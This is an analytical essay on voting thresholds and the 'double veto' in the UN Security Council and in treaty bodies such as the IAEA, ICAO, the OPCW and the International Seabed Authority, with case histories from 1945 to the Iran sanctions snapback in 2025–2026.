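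This is close to the division Evatt wanted in 1945, with the veto confined to enforcement. Its weak point was measures between inspection and sanctions. If the commission ordered a state to shut down a plant or surrender its plutonium, supporters could call the order a safeguard while the state called it a penalty. Under the Soviet proposal, such a dispute would probably have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union claimed a veto over how decisions were classified.

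The Atomic Energy Commission had no veto in its own proceedings. On 30 December it adopted its first report, including the ban on the veto, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, reporting for the New York Herald Tribune, in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*). Gromyko objected that the plan violated the Charter. The majority could only recommend ending the veto, because the report then went to the Security Council, where Gromyko could veto it, and no treaty could bind the Soviet Union without its consent.

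Baruch's condition may have achieved little even if Moscow had accepted it. A vote to punish a great power does not supply the means to do so, and a government willing to break the treaty would probably also defy the vote. A lawful decision would have let other states impose penalties together, without each having to justify acting alone, but this benefit was perhaps not worth losing an inspection system over. It is also unclear whether the Soviet offer of inspection was serious. The introduction to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, notes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable.

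### The IAEA: findings by majority, sanctions elsewhere

Ten years later, governments adopted a version of the same division in the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened for signature in October 1956. The agency promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. It has a General Conference of all members and a smaller Board of Governors, which does most of the governing, and no state has a veto in either.

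The Statute lists the decisions that require a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. In the Board, this applies only to the amount of the budget. In the General Conference, it applies to financial questions, amendments to the Statute, and the suspension of a member that persistently violates its obligations. All other decisions, including decisions to add questions or categories to the two-thirds list, require a simple majority of those present and voting.

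The default rule is therefore the reverse of the one in Article 27. The lower threshold applies unless a majority decides otherwise, so a Board member who thinks a question is too important for a simple majority has to persuade a majority to agree.

Many of the Board's most important decisions fall under this residual rule, including findings of non-compliance. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it must call on the state to remedy it and report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and voted in February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. Because abstentions do not count, a Board of thirty-five could make such a finding by twelve votes to eleven, with twelve abstentions.

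The Board can then cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials that the agency or its members have supplied. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. Decisions on economic sanctions and force remain with the Security Council, where the veto applies. A permanent member can thus block UN sanctions against a state but not an official finding that the state broke the rules. The Soviet Union had proposed roughly this division.

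The drafters also let a majority extend some technical definitions. The Statute defines "special fissionable material", the material at the centre of the inspection system, as plutonium-239, uranium-233, enriched uranium and any other fissionable material the Board adds by simple majority. The agency also sets safety standards by majority vote, but these apply automatically only to its own operations and to projects it assists. Other states have to ask for them. Governments accepted majority voting on safety partly because an outvoted state could usually ignore the result.

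The Statute protects the large nuclear states by giving them seats on the Board instead of a veto. The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" for seats on the next one, with further places for regions that have none of the ten. A state with a strong nuclear industry can therefore expect to remain on the Board, though the Board decides by majority who qualifies. If members cannot settle a dispute over the meaning of the Statute by negotiation, they must refer it to the International Court of Justice unless the parties agree on another method.

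The agency is hard to reform even without a veto. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. According to an IAEA guide, an amendment adopted in October 1999 had still not taken effect, and the number of acceptances required kept rising as new states joined. States can hold up an amendment for decades by failing to act, without voting against it.

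### Aviation standards and the price of opting out

The Chicago Convention of December 1944, which founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), predates the UN Charter. ICAO's Council, which originally had twenty-one member states, takes ordinary decisions by a majority of its members. To adopt an international technical standard, it needs a two-thirds vote of the Council at a meeting called for that purpose.

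The process has several steps:

1. A commission of technical experts, the Air Navigation Commission, considers a standard and recommends it to the Council.
2. The Council adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote, as part of one of the convention's Annexes. With twenty-one members, this took fourteen votes.
3. The Council sends it to every member state. It takes effect within three months, or after a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval in the meantime.
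4. A state that finds it impracticable to comply must immediately notify ICAO of the differences between its own practice and the standard. For an amendment to an existing standard, it has sixty days.
5. The Council tells all the other states about the difference.

In the third step, the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. ICAO now has 193 members, so opponents would need 97 of them to object in writing within a few months. A single government cannot stop the standard from taking effect for everyone else, but every member can keep its own rules, which is a weaker power than a veto.

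A state that opts out of a standard faces consequences that depend on what the standard covers. If an aircraft failed to meet an airworthiness standard when its government certified it, the certificate must list every failure, and the aircraft may fly internationally only with the permission of each state it enters. The same applies to a pilot whose licence falls short of the standard. States must recognise one another's certificates only if these meet the minimum standards, so a government that lowers its requirements gives other governments legal grounds to refuse its aircraft. Since 1992 the United States has also assessed whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to ICAO standards. If a government fails, the United States does not let its airlines add flights to American airports.

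A small country whose airline depends on landing in foreign capitals can hardly risk opting out of many ICAO standards. A country with a large market can opt out more easily, because foreign airlines want to fly there and other governments will hesitate to start a quarrel. Every state has the same formal right to differ, but in practice that right is most useful to the states that would have asked for a veto. No state can opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas, where no national law applies.

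This arrangement works because other states can usually keep a substandard aircraft out of their airspace. It would work badly for nuclear weapons or nerve gas, because a state that keeps its own rules endangers its neighbours, who cannot protect themselves by closing their borders.

States in ICAO can disagree about which kind of decision the Council is making, because a standard needs a two-thirds vote and an ordinary decision needs only a majority. The Council approves some detailed procedures for air navigation without the two-thirds vote, and these have a lower status than standards. If states disagree about whether the Council has used the right procedure, the convention treats the disagreement as a dispute over its interpretation. Under Article 84, reproduced on ICAO's *Settlement of disputes under Chapter XVIII of the Chicago Convention*, the Council decides such a dispute if negotiation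 fails, and members may not vote on their own disputes. The losing side can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or to the world court.

The same chapter contains a small example of what Baruch wanted, which was penalties that no state can veto. If the Council decides that an airline is defying a final decision, every member state must close its airspace to that airline. The Assembly must also suspend the vote of a state in default. The comparison is limited, because grounding an airline is far easier than disarming a great power.

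The drafters did include one veto, on membership. An enemy state of the Second World War could join only with a four-fifths vote of the Assembly, the approval of the general international organisation that the victors were planning, and the consent of any state it had "invaded or attacked" during the war. Only the attacked states held this veto. They could not easily extend it to technical standards by claiming that a standard was really a question of admission, because the drafters had described the event that triggered the veto instead of naming a broad class like "all other matters".

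### Article 18 and the seat of China

Article 18 of the UN Charter requires two-thirds of those voting in the General Assembly to approve decisions on "important questions". It lists some of these, including recommendations on peace and security, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. A simple majority can add categories to the list, as Argentina pointed out in 1948. The IAEA Statute, drafted a decade later, uses almost the same formula.

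The largest test of Article 18 was over which government should represent China, the same question that lay behind the vote of September 1950. Article 18 does not list disputes over representation among its important questions. For a decade the United States had persuaded the Assembly to postpone the subject each year, but its margin was shrinking as new states joined. In 1961 it asked the Assembly to decide that any proposal to change China's representation was an important question.

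| Year | Question | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Require two-thirds to change China's representation | 61 | 34 | 7 | Adopted |
| 1970 | Keep the two-thirds requirement | 66 | 52 | 7 | Adopted |
| 1970 | Seat the People's Republic and remove the Republic of China | 51 | 49 | 25 | Not adopted |
| 1971 | Require two-thirds to remove the Republic of China | 55 | 59 | 15 | Rejected |
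| 1971 | Seat the People's Republic and remove the Republic of China | 76 | 35 | 17 | Adopted |

In 1961 the classification made no immediate difference, because the proposal to seat the People's Republic failed to win even a simple majority. In 1970 it decided the outcome, because supporters of the People's Republic outnumbered opponents for the first time, but their 51 votes out of 100 were 16 short of two-thirds.

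Neither vote to impose the higher threshold reached two-thirds itself, which would have taken 64 votes in 1961 and 79 in 1970. A simple majority could therefore make it harder for later majorities to act. The two-thirds requirement was useful because a government could help Washington by supporting it and still avoid an open vote against Beijing. In 1970, at least 17 of the 66 members that supported the requirement did not then vote against the People's Republic.

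In 1971 the United States narrowed its motion to proposals that would deprive the Republic of China of its representation. It argued that removing a government from the UN amounted to expelling a member, which Article 18 already lists as an important question. Supporters of the People's Republic replied that China was the member and would remain one, and that the Assembly was only deciding who represented it. This motion also needed only a simple majority, but it failed by 55 votes to 59. It would have passed if three members had changed sides.

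The final vote of 76 to 35 was two more than two-thirds, so the People's Republic might have won under either rule. But by then the Assembly had rejected the motion to require two-thirds and the Republic of China's delegation had announced its withdrawal, so governments had less reason to hold out. We can't know how they would have voted if the motion had passed. The People's Republic also took over China's seat in the Security Council, so a simple-majority vote on how to apply Article 18 helped determine who would hold one of the five vetoes.

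No single state could have produced these results by its vote alone, so Article 18 rules out a double veto. But it puts minorities at risk. The list of important questions protects a minority of more than a third, and if a simple majority can decide that a proposal is not an expulsion, it can remove that protection when the minority needs it. Article 18 expressly allows a simple majority only to add categories. It does not specify who decides whether a proposal falls within an existing category, and in practice a simple majority decided this.

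### Chemical weapons: the higher majority decides

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, protects minorities more firmly. It bans chemical weapons and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to verify their destruction. *Article VIII The Organization* sets the voting rules and divides questions into procedure and substance, as the Security Council does.

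In the annual Conference of all parties, procedural questions need a simple majority of those voting. On substantive questions, the Conference should seek consensus. If it fails, the chairman must delay the vote for 24 hours and try again to reach consensus, after which two-thirds of those voting can decide. The Executive Council calculates majorities from all 41 of its members, so a procedural decision needs 21 votes, a substantive one needs 28, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

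In both bodies, if members disagree about whether a question is one of substance, they must treat it as one unless the majority required for matters of substance decides otherwise. Fourteen members of the Executive Council, acting together, can therefore follow the two steps of a double veto, first refusing to treat a question as procedural and then defeating it as a matter of substance.

This rule makes the classification vote almost redundant. If 28 members are willing to call a proposal procedural to pass it, they can pass it as a matter of substance anyway. A disputed question is therefore treated as one of substance unless some members who oppose the proposal still think it is procedural, as the United States did over the invitation to the People's Republic in 1950.

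The OPCW Council's vote on Syria in July 2020 shows how the threshold works. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that OPCW investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. The Council acted on the finding by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the decision, which either could have vetoed in the Security Council. It would have failed in the OPCW Council if two of its supporters had abstained. In April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, by 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions. For cases of particular gravity and urgency, the convention provides for a report to the General Assembly and the Security Council, so heavier sanctions depend on the permanent members here too.

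#### Inspections that go ahead unless members stop them

The sponsors of the UN Charter had insisted that a permanent member could veto an investigation. The Chemical Weapons Convention reversed this for challenge inspections. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows any party that suspects a violation to request an inspection of any site on another party's territory. The Director-General checks that the request has the required contents and begins preparations.

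The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote, within twelve hours of receiving the request, that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That requires 31 of the 41 members. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state it suspects may take part, so if both sit on the Council, the opponents need 31 of the remaining 39. The Council's discussions may not delay the inspectors.

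A member that wants to prevent an inspection must assemble a very large majority overnight. Calling the inspection a matter of substance would not help, because the convention already specifies the vote. The suspected state may, however, shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to the convention. The accuser also bears the political consequences of requesting an inspection. The lack of a veto is of limited use if no state is willing to ask for a challenge inspection, and none did in the convention's first twenty years.

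#### Amendments and technical changes

Every party to the convention can veto an amendment. Under *CWC Treaty Article 15*, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties and fails if any party votes against it. The article makes it easier to change the annexes when the change concerns only administrative or technical matters. The Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the change takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the Conference decides by the majority required for matters of substance.

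This is the closest parallel to the problem in Article 27. A state that opposes a technical change has reason to call it an amendment, because a single state can block an amendment, but it cannot veto the classification. When a party objects to a change, the Conference also decides whether the change is technical enough for the easier route, and a two-thirds majority can settle that question. The drafters put all changes to the lists of controlled chemicals on the easier route, so nobody has to classify them. They excluded the detailed rules for challenge inspections from that route, so one state can still veto changes to those rules.

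After the attempted murder of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, the list of the most dangerous chemicals. The Executive Council approved the proposal in January 2019. Russia had proposed five additions of its own. According to Arms Control Today, the OPCW's technical staff thought four of the five met the guidelines, but Russia refused to drop the fifth, and the Council rejected the whole proposal in February.

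On 10 April Russia objected to the Western proposal. Its foreign ministry called the text scientifically substandard and suggested that the parties consider both proposals as a package (Sanders-Zakre, *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*, 2019). Because of the objection, all the parties had to decide on the change in November. Russia gave way after other states accepted a revised version of its own proposal (Arms Control Today, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*). The Conference adopted the additions by consensus on 27 November, the first time it had updated the list (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*, 2019). The title of the decision on the Western proposal calls the change technical (Government of Canada, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2021).

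Russia's objection still delayed the change by about a year. Without it, the January decision would have taken effect that summer. The changes instead entered into force in June 2020, and the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) covers two sets of additions. The objection also let Russia bargain over the change. With a veto over classification, Russia could have demanded much more or prevented the change altogether.

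### The Seabed Authority and a double veto for every member

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has the most elaborate voting rules. The United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*, from the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, gives it an Assembly of all members and a Council of 36. The Assembly has the same classification rule as the chemical weapons body. The drafters created four levels of decision for the Council.

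| Kind of question in the Council under the 1982 text | Vote required | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Majority of those voting | Conduct of meetings |
| First list of substantive questions | Two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of all members | Directives to the Authority's own mining company |
| Second list of substantive questions | Three-quarters of those voting, including a majority of all members | Emergency orders, supervision of inspectors, the proposed budget |
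| Third list of substantive questions | Consensus | Mining regulations, sharing of revenue, amendments to the mining rules |

The convention defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection", so a member can abstain without blocking a decision, but any one of the 36 can block it by objecting. The president has fourteen days to find out whether any member would object. If one would, a committee of up to nine members has another fourteen days to find a text that everyone can accept. If the committee fails, it must report the grounds for the opposition. A state that blocks a decision therefore has to let others examine its reasons, but no rule requires this of a permanent member of the Security Council.

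ICAO adopts technical rules by a two-thirds vote, whereas the seabed regulations need consensus. This is probably because a state can opt out of most aviation standards, while the seabed regulations bind every miner. Governments accept being outvoted more readily if they can keep their own rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception, because its list of chemicals binds every party and a two-thirds vote can change it.

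The Council's classification rule is also stricter than it looks. If members disagree about which level a question belongs to, it goes to the highest level in dispute, unless the Council decides otherwise by the majority for that level or by consensus. When one of the levels in dispute is consensus, a single member can do the following:

1. It claims that a proposal is really a mining regulation and needs consensus. The other 35 members disagree, but the Council can adopt their view only by consensus, and the member objects. The proposal stays at the highest level.
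2. The Council takes up the proposal itself. The member objects again, and the proposal fails.

This is a double veto, and the convention gives it to all 36 members. They can rely on the treaty itself, whereas the permanent members of the Security Council rely on a disputed statement from 1945. The residual rule has a similar flaw, because the Council must choose the level by consensus when a question is on none of the lists and the Authority's rules do not cover it. One member can block that choice, and the treaty provides no fallback.

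Some delegates objected to blocking powers during the negotiations. In a drafting debate recorded by the United Nations, Iraq expressed reservations about a "right of veto" in one version of the Council's voting article. The Soviet delegate called the proposed system of blocking votes unacceptable, even though his country had used the double veto more than any other.

#### The 1994 changes

The United States and other industrial countries stayed out of the 1982 convention, partly because they objected to how the Authority would make decisions. In 1994 governments agreed to modify the convention. *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex* (Wolfrum 1995) explains the new system, which replaced the two lists of majority decisions with a single rule. A substantive decision now needs two-thirds of those voting, and a majority in any of four "chambers" can block it. The chambers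 are four large consumers of the minerals, four large investors in seabed mining, four large exporters, and the developing countries elected to the remaining seats.

Three consumers, three investors or three exporters can therefore block a substantive decision. The developing countries' chamber needs more votes to do so, about eleven by an American estimate that Wolfrum quotes. States outside all the chambers can block a proposal only as part of a group of thirteen, which is enough to deny it a two-thirds majority. These rules give small groups with a shared economic interest a veto, but a state needs at least two allies with the same interest to use it.

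The agreement left the consensus list in place. Wolfrum argues that consensus now protects mining more than it threatens it, because one state can prevent changes to regulations already in force. He also points out that the agreement stops states from using the absence of regulations to block mining. Otherwise, a state could have refused to agree to any regulations and then argued that no mining could begin without them.

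The agreement also made mining applications harder to obstruct by requiring a vote to stop them rather than to approve them, as with the challenge inspection. An expert commission examines each plan of work and can recommend it by a simple majority if it cannot reach consensus. A recommended plan then passes unless the Council rejects it within 60 days, which takes two-thirds of those voting and a majority in every chamber. Two members of a four-state chamber can therefore save a plan by denying its opponents a majority there.

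It is less clear whether the 1982 classification rule survived. The text of the 1994 agreement in the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library cancels the paragraphs on two-thirds and three-quarters majorities but not the one on disputed categories. The Council's rules of procedure (International Seabed Authority, 1996) do not repeat the classification rule. Instead, the president's ruling on a point of order stands unless a majority of those voting overrules it.

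A president who ruled that a proposal was procedural could therefore set off the same argument that the Security Council had in 1948 and 1950. A lone objector would need a majority to reverse the ruling under the rules of procedure, but would win under the convention, at least if it claimed that the proposal needed consensus. The convention should prevail, because a body's internal rules cannot override the treaty that created it, and the introductory note to the rules requires members to apply them in line with the convention and the 1994 agreement. But a president with majority support for the ruling might still announce that the proposal had passed, as Jebb did.

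### Which rules can reproduce a double veto

A state can carry out a double veto alone only under three conditions:

- It can defeat a decision in the stricter category by itself.
- A question stays in that category when members cannot agree where it belongs.
- It can by itself defeat a motion to place the question elsewhere.

All three hold in the Security Council if the San Francisco Statement applies. The treaty bodies differ in which conditions they meet.

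| Body | Stricter category | Rule for unlisted questions | Who settles a disputed category | Double veto by one state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Everything not procedural | Veto applies | Nine members, including all five permanent members (San Francisco Statement) | Yes, by a permanent member |
| General Assembly | Important questions, by two-thirds | Simple majority | Simple majority | No |
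| IAEA Board | Budget, by two-thirds | Simple majority | Simple majority can add categories; the Court hears disputes over the Statute | No |
| ICAO Council | Standards, by two-thirds | Majority of all members | Council without the parties to the dispute, subject to appeal | No |
| OPCW Executive Council | Substance, by two-thirds of all members | Treated as substance if disputed | Two-thirds of all members | No, it takes 14 of 41 |
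| Changes to the chemical weapons treaty | Amendments, which one party can block | Amendment procedure | Two-thirds of the Conference | No |
| Seabed Council | Consensus questions, which one member can block | Council chooses the level by consensus | Consensus, if that level is in dispute | Yes, by any member |

No state can defeat a decision alone in the General Assembly, the IAEA Board, ICAO's Council or the OPCW's Executive Council, so a double veto cannot arise in them. A bad rule for classifying decisions can let a minority in such a body block more than its founders intended, but it cannot give a single state a veto.

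The two remaining cases matter more for a treaty that keeps some vetoes, because each lets one state block certain decisions. They differ in who classifies a disputed question. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, two-thirds of the parties can decide that a change is technical, so a single state cannot extend its veto on amendments to cover that change. In the Seabed Council, a state can also veto a finding that its veto does not apply. A treaty can therefore contain a veto without a double veto, provided that the state holding the veto cannot decide alone what it covers.

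A two-thirds rule for classification leaves a way around the veto. If two-thirds of the parties dislike the veto holder's objection to an amendment, they may be tempted to call the amendment technical, much as the Assembly's majority decided in 1971 that removing a government was not an expulsion. The risk is smaller than under Article 18, because two-thirds are harder to assemble than half. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces it further by naming the annexes and sections that belong to each route. A majority could stretch the word "technical", but it would find it much harder to claim that an amendment to the section on challenge inspections was a change to the list of chemicals.

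## 1960 to 2026: procedural votes in the Council after the double veto fell out of use

Members of the Security Council stopped voting on the preliminary question of whether a draft was procedural or substantive, but the Council never adopted a classification rule like those in the chemical weapons and atomic energy treaties. According to Sievers and Daws, members have implicitly agreed on the answer in every vote on a resolution since 1959. Permanent members still lose procedural votes, and at least one has done so in almost every year since 2014.

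### Why members stopped voting on the category

By the late 1950s, members had accepted ten matters as procedural. Four concern the agenda: including an item, ordering the items, deferring an item, and removing an item from the list of matters before the Council. Two are suspending and adjourning a meeting. The other four are invitations to take part, rulings of the president, the conduct of business, and calling an emergency special session of the General Assembly.

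Sievers and Daws think the old disputes ended because members gradually worked out how to handle the two subjects behind most of them, subsidiary organs and the Council's dealings with the Assembly.

The permanent members largely kept their veto over subsidiary organs that collect facts. In October 2017, Russia vetoed an extension of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which identified users of chemical weapons in Syria. The extension's supporters had treated it as substantive, though they could have called it procedural, as the Council's president had done with the Laos sub-committee in 1959. On dealings with the Assembly, the majority gained a reliable way around the veto.

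The Laos ruling probably discouraged both sides from reopening the dispute over whether a matter was procedural. If that came to a vote, the majority risked the president returning to the practice of 1948, and a permanent member risked losing as the Soviet Union had. Supporters of a fact-finding body also had a reason to bargain for the great powers' consent first, because such a body works better with their cooperation.

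### Calling the Assembly over a permanent member's vote

In November 1950 the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution for cases in which disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. If the Assembly is not in session, any seven Council members (nine since 1965) or a majority of all UN members can summon it within 24 hours. Vyshinsky maintained that the veto applied to such a call, and the Assembly could not settle that question by its own resolution.

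In 1956 the Council treated votes to call an emergency session of the General Assembly as procedural, so permanent members could not veto them. On 31 October France and the United Kingdom voted against calling a session on the fighting in Egypt, in which both were intervening. The motion received exactly the seven votes it needed, and the Assembly met. Four days later the Soviet Union lost a similar vote over Hungary.

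Russia was outvoted in the same way in 2022. The Council held three votes on Ukraine within four weeks, before and after the Russian invasion.

| Date in 2022 | Question | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Hold a public meeting on Russian troops near Ukraine | 10 | 2 | 3 | Adopted |
| 25 February | Deplore the invasion and demand withdrawal | 11 | 1 | 3 | Vetoed by Russia |
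| 27 February | Call an emergency special session of the Assembly | 11 | 1 | 3 | Adopted |

The two February votes were identical, with China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstaining both times. The Assembly opened its session the next day. On 2 March it voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw its forces. The demand did not bind Russia, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters.

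A Council majority that can summon the General Assembly seldom needs to request recommendations from it, because the Assembly, once in session, may recommend whatever it likes. Gromyko blocked such a request over Greece in 1947.

### Procedural votes since 2000

*Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) lists 32 procedural votes up to August 2025. It covers only formal meetings, because the Council's rules of procedure do not apply to closed consultations, informal dialogues or the video conferences that members held during the Covid-19 pandemic. The votes are sorted below by subject and result.

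| Subject of the vote | Votes | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting the agenda | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| Inviting speakers, or deciding how they take part | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Adjourning a meeting | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Order of voting on two drafts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 18 | 14 |

The totals in the list and its commentary differ. The list has 32 votes: five from the first decade, twelve from the second and fifteen since 2020. In the commentary, the second decade has thirteen votes, and the overall total is given once as 31. The list also omits the vote of 27 February 2022 on the emergency session. Adding that vote and two agenda votes on Iran in 2026 brings the number of procedural votes since 2000 to at least 35, including at least 21 on the agenda.

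Agenda votes are common because rule 9 makes adopting the agenda the first business of every formal meeting. A member that dislikes the subject, the timing or the only scheduled speaker can object then to try to stop the meeting. In 2018, for example, Russia and China objected to a meeting at which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights was to speak about Syria. The agenda failed, with eight votes for, four against and three abstentions. The commissioner gave the briefing at an informal meeting immediately afterwards.

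The High Commissioner had twice as many supporters as opponents but was one vote short, because abstaining has the same effect as voting no. In March 2024 Russia asked for a meeting on the twenty-fifth anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Nobody voted against the agenda, but twelve members abstained and the meeting did not take place. Russia tried again three days later under a different agenda item, but failed because nine members abstained.

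Because abstentions count against a proposal, the wording of a procedural question can decide the result, as it did in the 1940s. In 2020 Russia, which held the presidency, proposed inviting José Bustani, a former head of the OPCW, to speak about Syria. After some initial confusion about how to word the question, members voted on whether to invite him, and the proposal failed with three votes for, six against and six abstentions. If they had voted on whether to reject the invitation, the six opponents would have been three short of the nine votes needed, and he could have spoken.

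Russia, China or both objected to thirteen of the eighteen proposals that passed, and the other five passed unanimously. Russia also made or requested eleven of the fourteen that failed. The lack of a veto on procedure has therefore hurt Russia far more than it has hurt the Western permanent members, which could usually find nine votes, or at least enough abstentions to keep an opponent from reaching nine. But they do not always win. In February 2025, France and the United Kingdom tried to delay a vote on an American draft on Ukraine by a day. They received only six votes, with the United States opposed, and the Council adopted the draft that afternoon.

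Sievers and Daws found no case in which the five permanent members voted together against the elected ones, so in this period the elected members have never used their power to outvote all five. Sievers and Daws list five unanimous votes, one from 2003 and four from March 2024, although they wrote that the 2003 vote was the only one that had not divided the permanent members. The permanent members took different positions in the other 27 votes.

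The paper reports signs that procedural votes are becoming more frequent, with a peak of eight in 2024. Six of those eight came from the dispute over the NATO anniversary. Russia demanded four of the six on unrelated agendas, apparently to protest its defeat, and every member, including Russia, voted for those agendas. Excluding the six, the Council held nine procedural votes in a little over five and a half years, compared with twelve in the whole previous decade, which is still a modest increase.

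Members that ask for a procedural vote usually know they will lose. Sievers and Daws thought the outcome was predictable in every case except the one about the High Commissioner. Members that ask for these votes mostly want to put their opposition on the record and make others take sides in public.

### The double veto in reserve

Sievers and Daws maintain that a permanent member could still use a double veto, except on the adoption of an agenda. They worked through an example in August 2020. The United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran two years earlier but claimed the right to use the agreement's snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions. If another member had proposed a resolution denying this right and presented it as procedural, the United States could have defeated it with a double veto.

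Nobody had to test this, because most members rejected the American claim and the Council's president, Indonesia's delegate, declined to take further action for lack of consensus. The United States could have used a double veto to block a resolution against it, but not to make the president act on its claim.

The rules for choosing a Secretary-General may be another case. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto. It is less clear whether a permanent member can also veto a decision on how to run the selection. Campaigners for a more open process have called such decisions procedural, but these decisions are not in the San Francisco Statement, the Assembly's 1949 list, or the list of ten accepted matters.

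The Council tests support for candidates in informal secret ballots called straw polls. In May 2026 its members failed to agree on publishing the results, according to a United Nations transcript of a debate that August, although the numbers leak within hours. If nine members had forced a vote on publication and one permanent member had voted against, the president could have announced that the motion had passed. The permanent member could then have demanded a vote on whether the motion was procedural and cast a veto in that vote. The president could have accepted that veto or ignored it, as Italy's delegate ignored one in 1959. Sievers and Daws conclude that nobody can know which would happen until the Council faces a real case.

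Members have avoided one by keeping the selection informal and working by consensus, but the process has still been slow. On 7 December 2026, after ten straw polls, diplomats were planning an eleventh for that week (Brunnstrom (2026), in *Security Council plans 11th poll in effort to agree on new UN chief*).

### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes otherwise

The longest procedural dispute of recent years began with an attempt to design a decision that no permanent member could veto. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the Council endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231. The Western powers wanted the power to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so.

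The negotiators therefore had the Council vote on continuing sanctions relief instead of on restoring sanctions. Under paragraph 11 of the resolution, a party to the agreement can notify the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance. As Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025) explains, the Council must then vote within 30 days on a draft to continue the relief, and the old sanctions return automatically if the draft fails. A permanent member that wants sanctions can veto the draft, whereas one that opposes them needs nine votes and no veto from another permanent member. The rules on challenge inspections and seabed mining plans similarly put the burden on those who want to stop an inspection or a plan.

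France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025. South Korea, which held the presidency in September, tabled a draft as the resolution required. Its single operative paragraph would have kept the old sanctions lifted, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). On 19 September four members voted for the draft (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to UN Press.

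France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the nine opponents. Any one of these three could have vetoed the draft and brought the sanctions back, even if the other fourteen members had voted for it.

Russia and China then proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, to allow more time for talks. The Council rejected their draft on 26 September by the same count, four to nine with two abstentions (UN Press). The 30 days ran out the next day. In the view of most members, this restored six earlier resolutions, the sanctions committee that resolution 1737 had created in 2006, and a panel of experts to assist it.

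### Did the mechanism work?

Russia and China deny that any of this had legal effect. In a Council debate in March 2026, transcribed in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), Russia argued that the three European states had broken the agreement by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits and by keeping sanctions that they should have lifted in October 2023. In its view, a party in breach cannot invoke the agreement against others. It also argued that the three states had skipped a dispute procedure that had to come first. Russia concluded that the notification was void, that the vote of 19 September had no legal effect, and that resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, taking Iran's nuclear programme off the Council's list.

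The European states replied that they had followed paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution exactly. France pointed out that the UN Secretariat and the IAEA both treated the old resolutions as restored, and that governments from several regions were applying to the committee for exemptions from the sanctions.

Russia's complaint about the dispute procedure is its better argument, because the agreement did prescribe such a procedure. The Europeans claimed to have used it in 2020, and Russia answered that procedural flaws had kept it from starting. But paragraph 11 depends on what the notifying state believes, and does not require anybody to confirm that belief. China made a weaker argument, that the Council had never reached a consensus on whether the three states could invoke the mechanism. If they had needed a consensus, Russia or China could have blocked the return of sanctions, and the mechanism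 was meant to prevent such blocking.

The drafters of resolution 2231 removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions but did not specify who would settle a dispute over whether a notification was valid. Article 27 has the same gap. No single state could block the vote, but two states could reject it as invalid, and they had ways other than a veto to act on that rejection.

### What eleven votes could do in 2026

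The revived committee had to report to the Council every 90 days. In March 2026 the United States held the presidency and planned a meeting on the committee's work. China and Russia blocked the Council's programme of work for the month because it included the meeting, so the United States circulated an informal "plan of work" instead. Because the committee had no chair, the United States also drafted its report. According to the summary in Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the report recorded that the committee had held no meetings since September, but had received nine requests to release frozen assets and had objected to none. China and Russia had responded to each request by writing that they did not recognise the committee.

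The committee adopts its reports by consensus. The United States used a "no-objection procedure", under which a text passes unless a member objects by a deadline. China and Russia objected, so there was no report.

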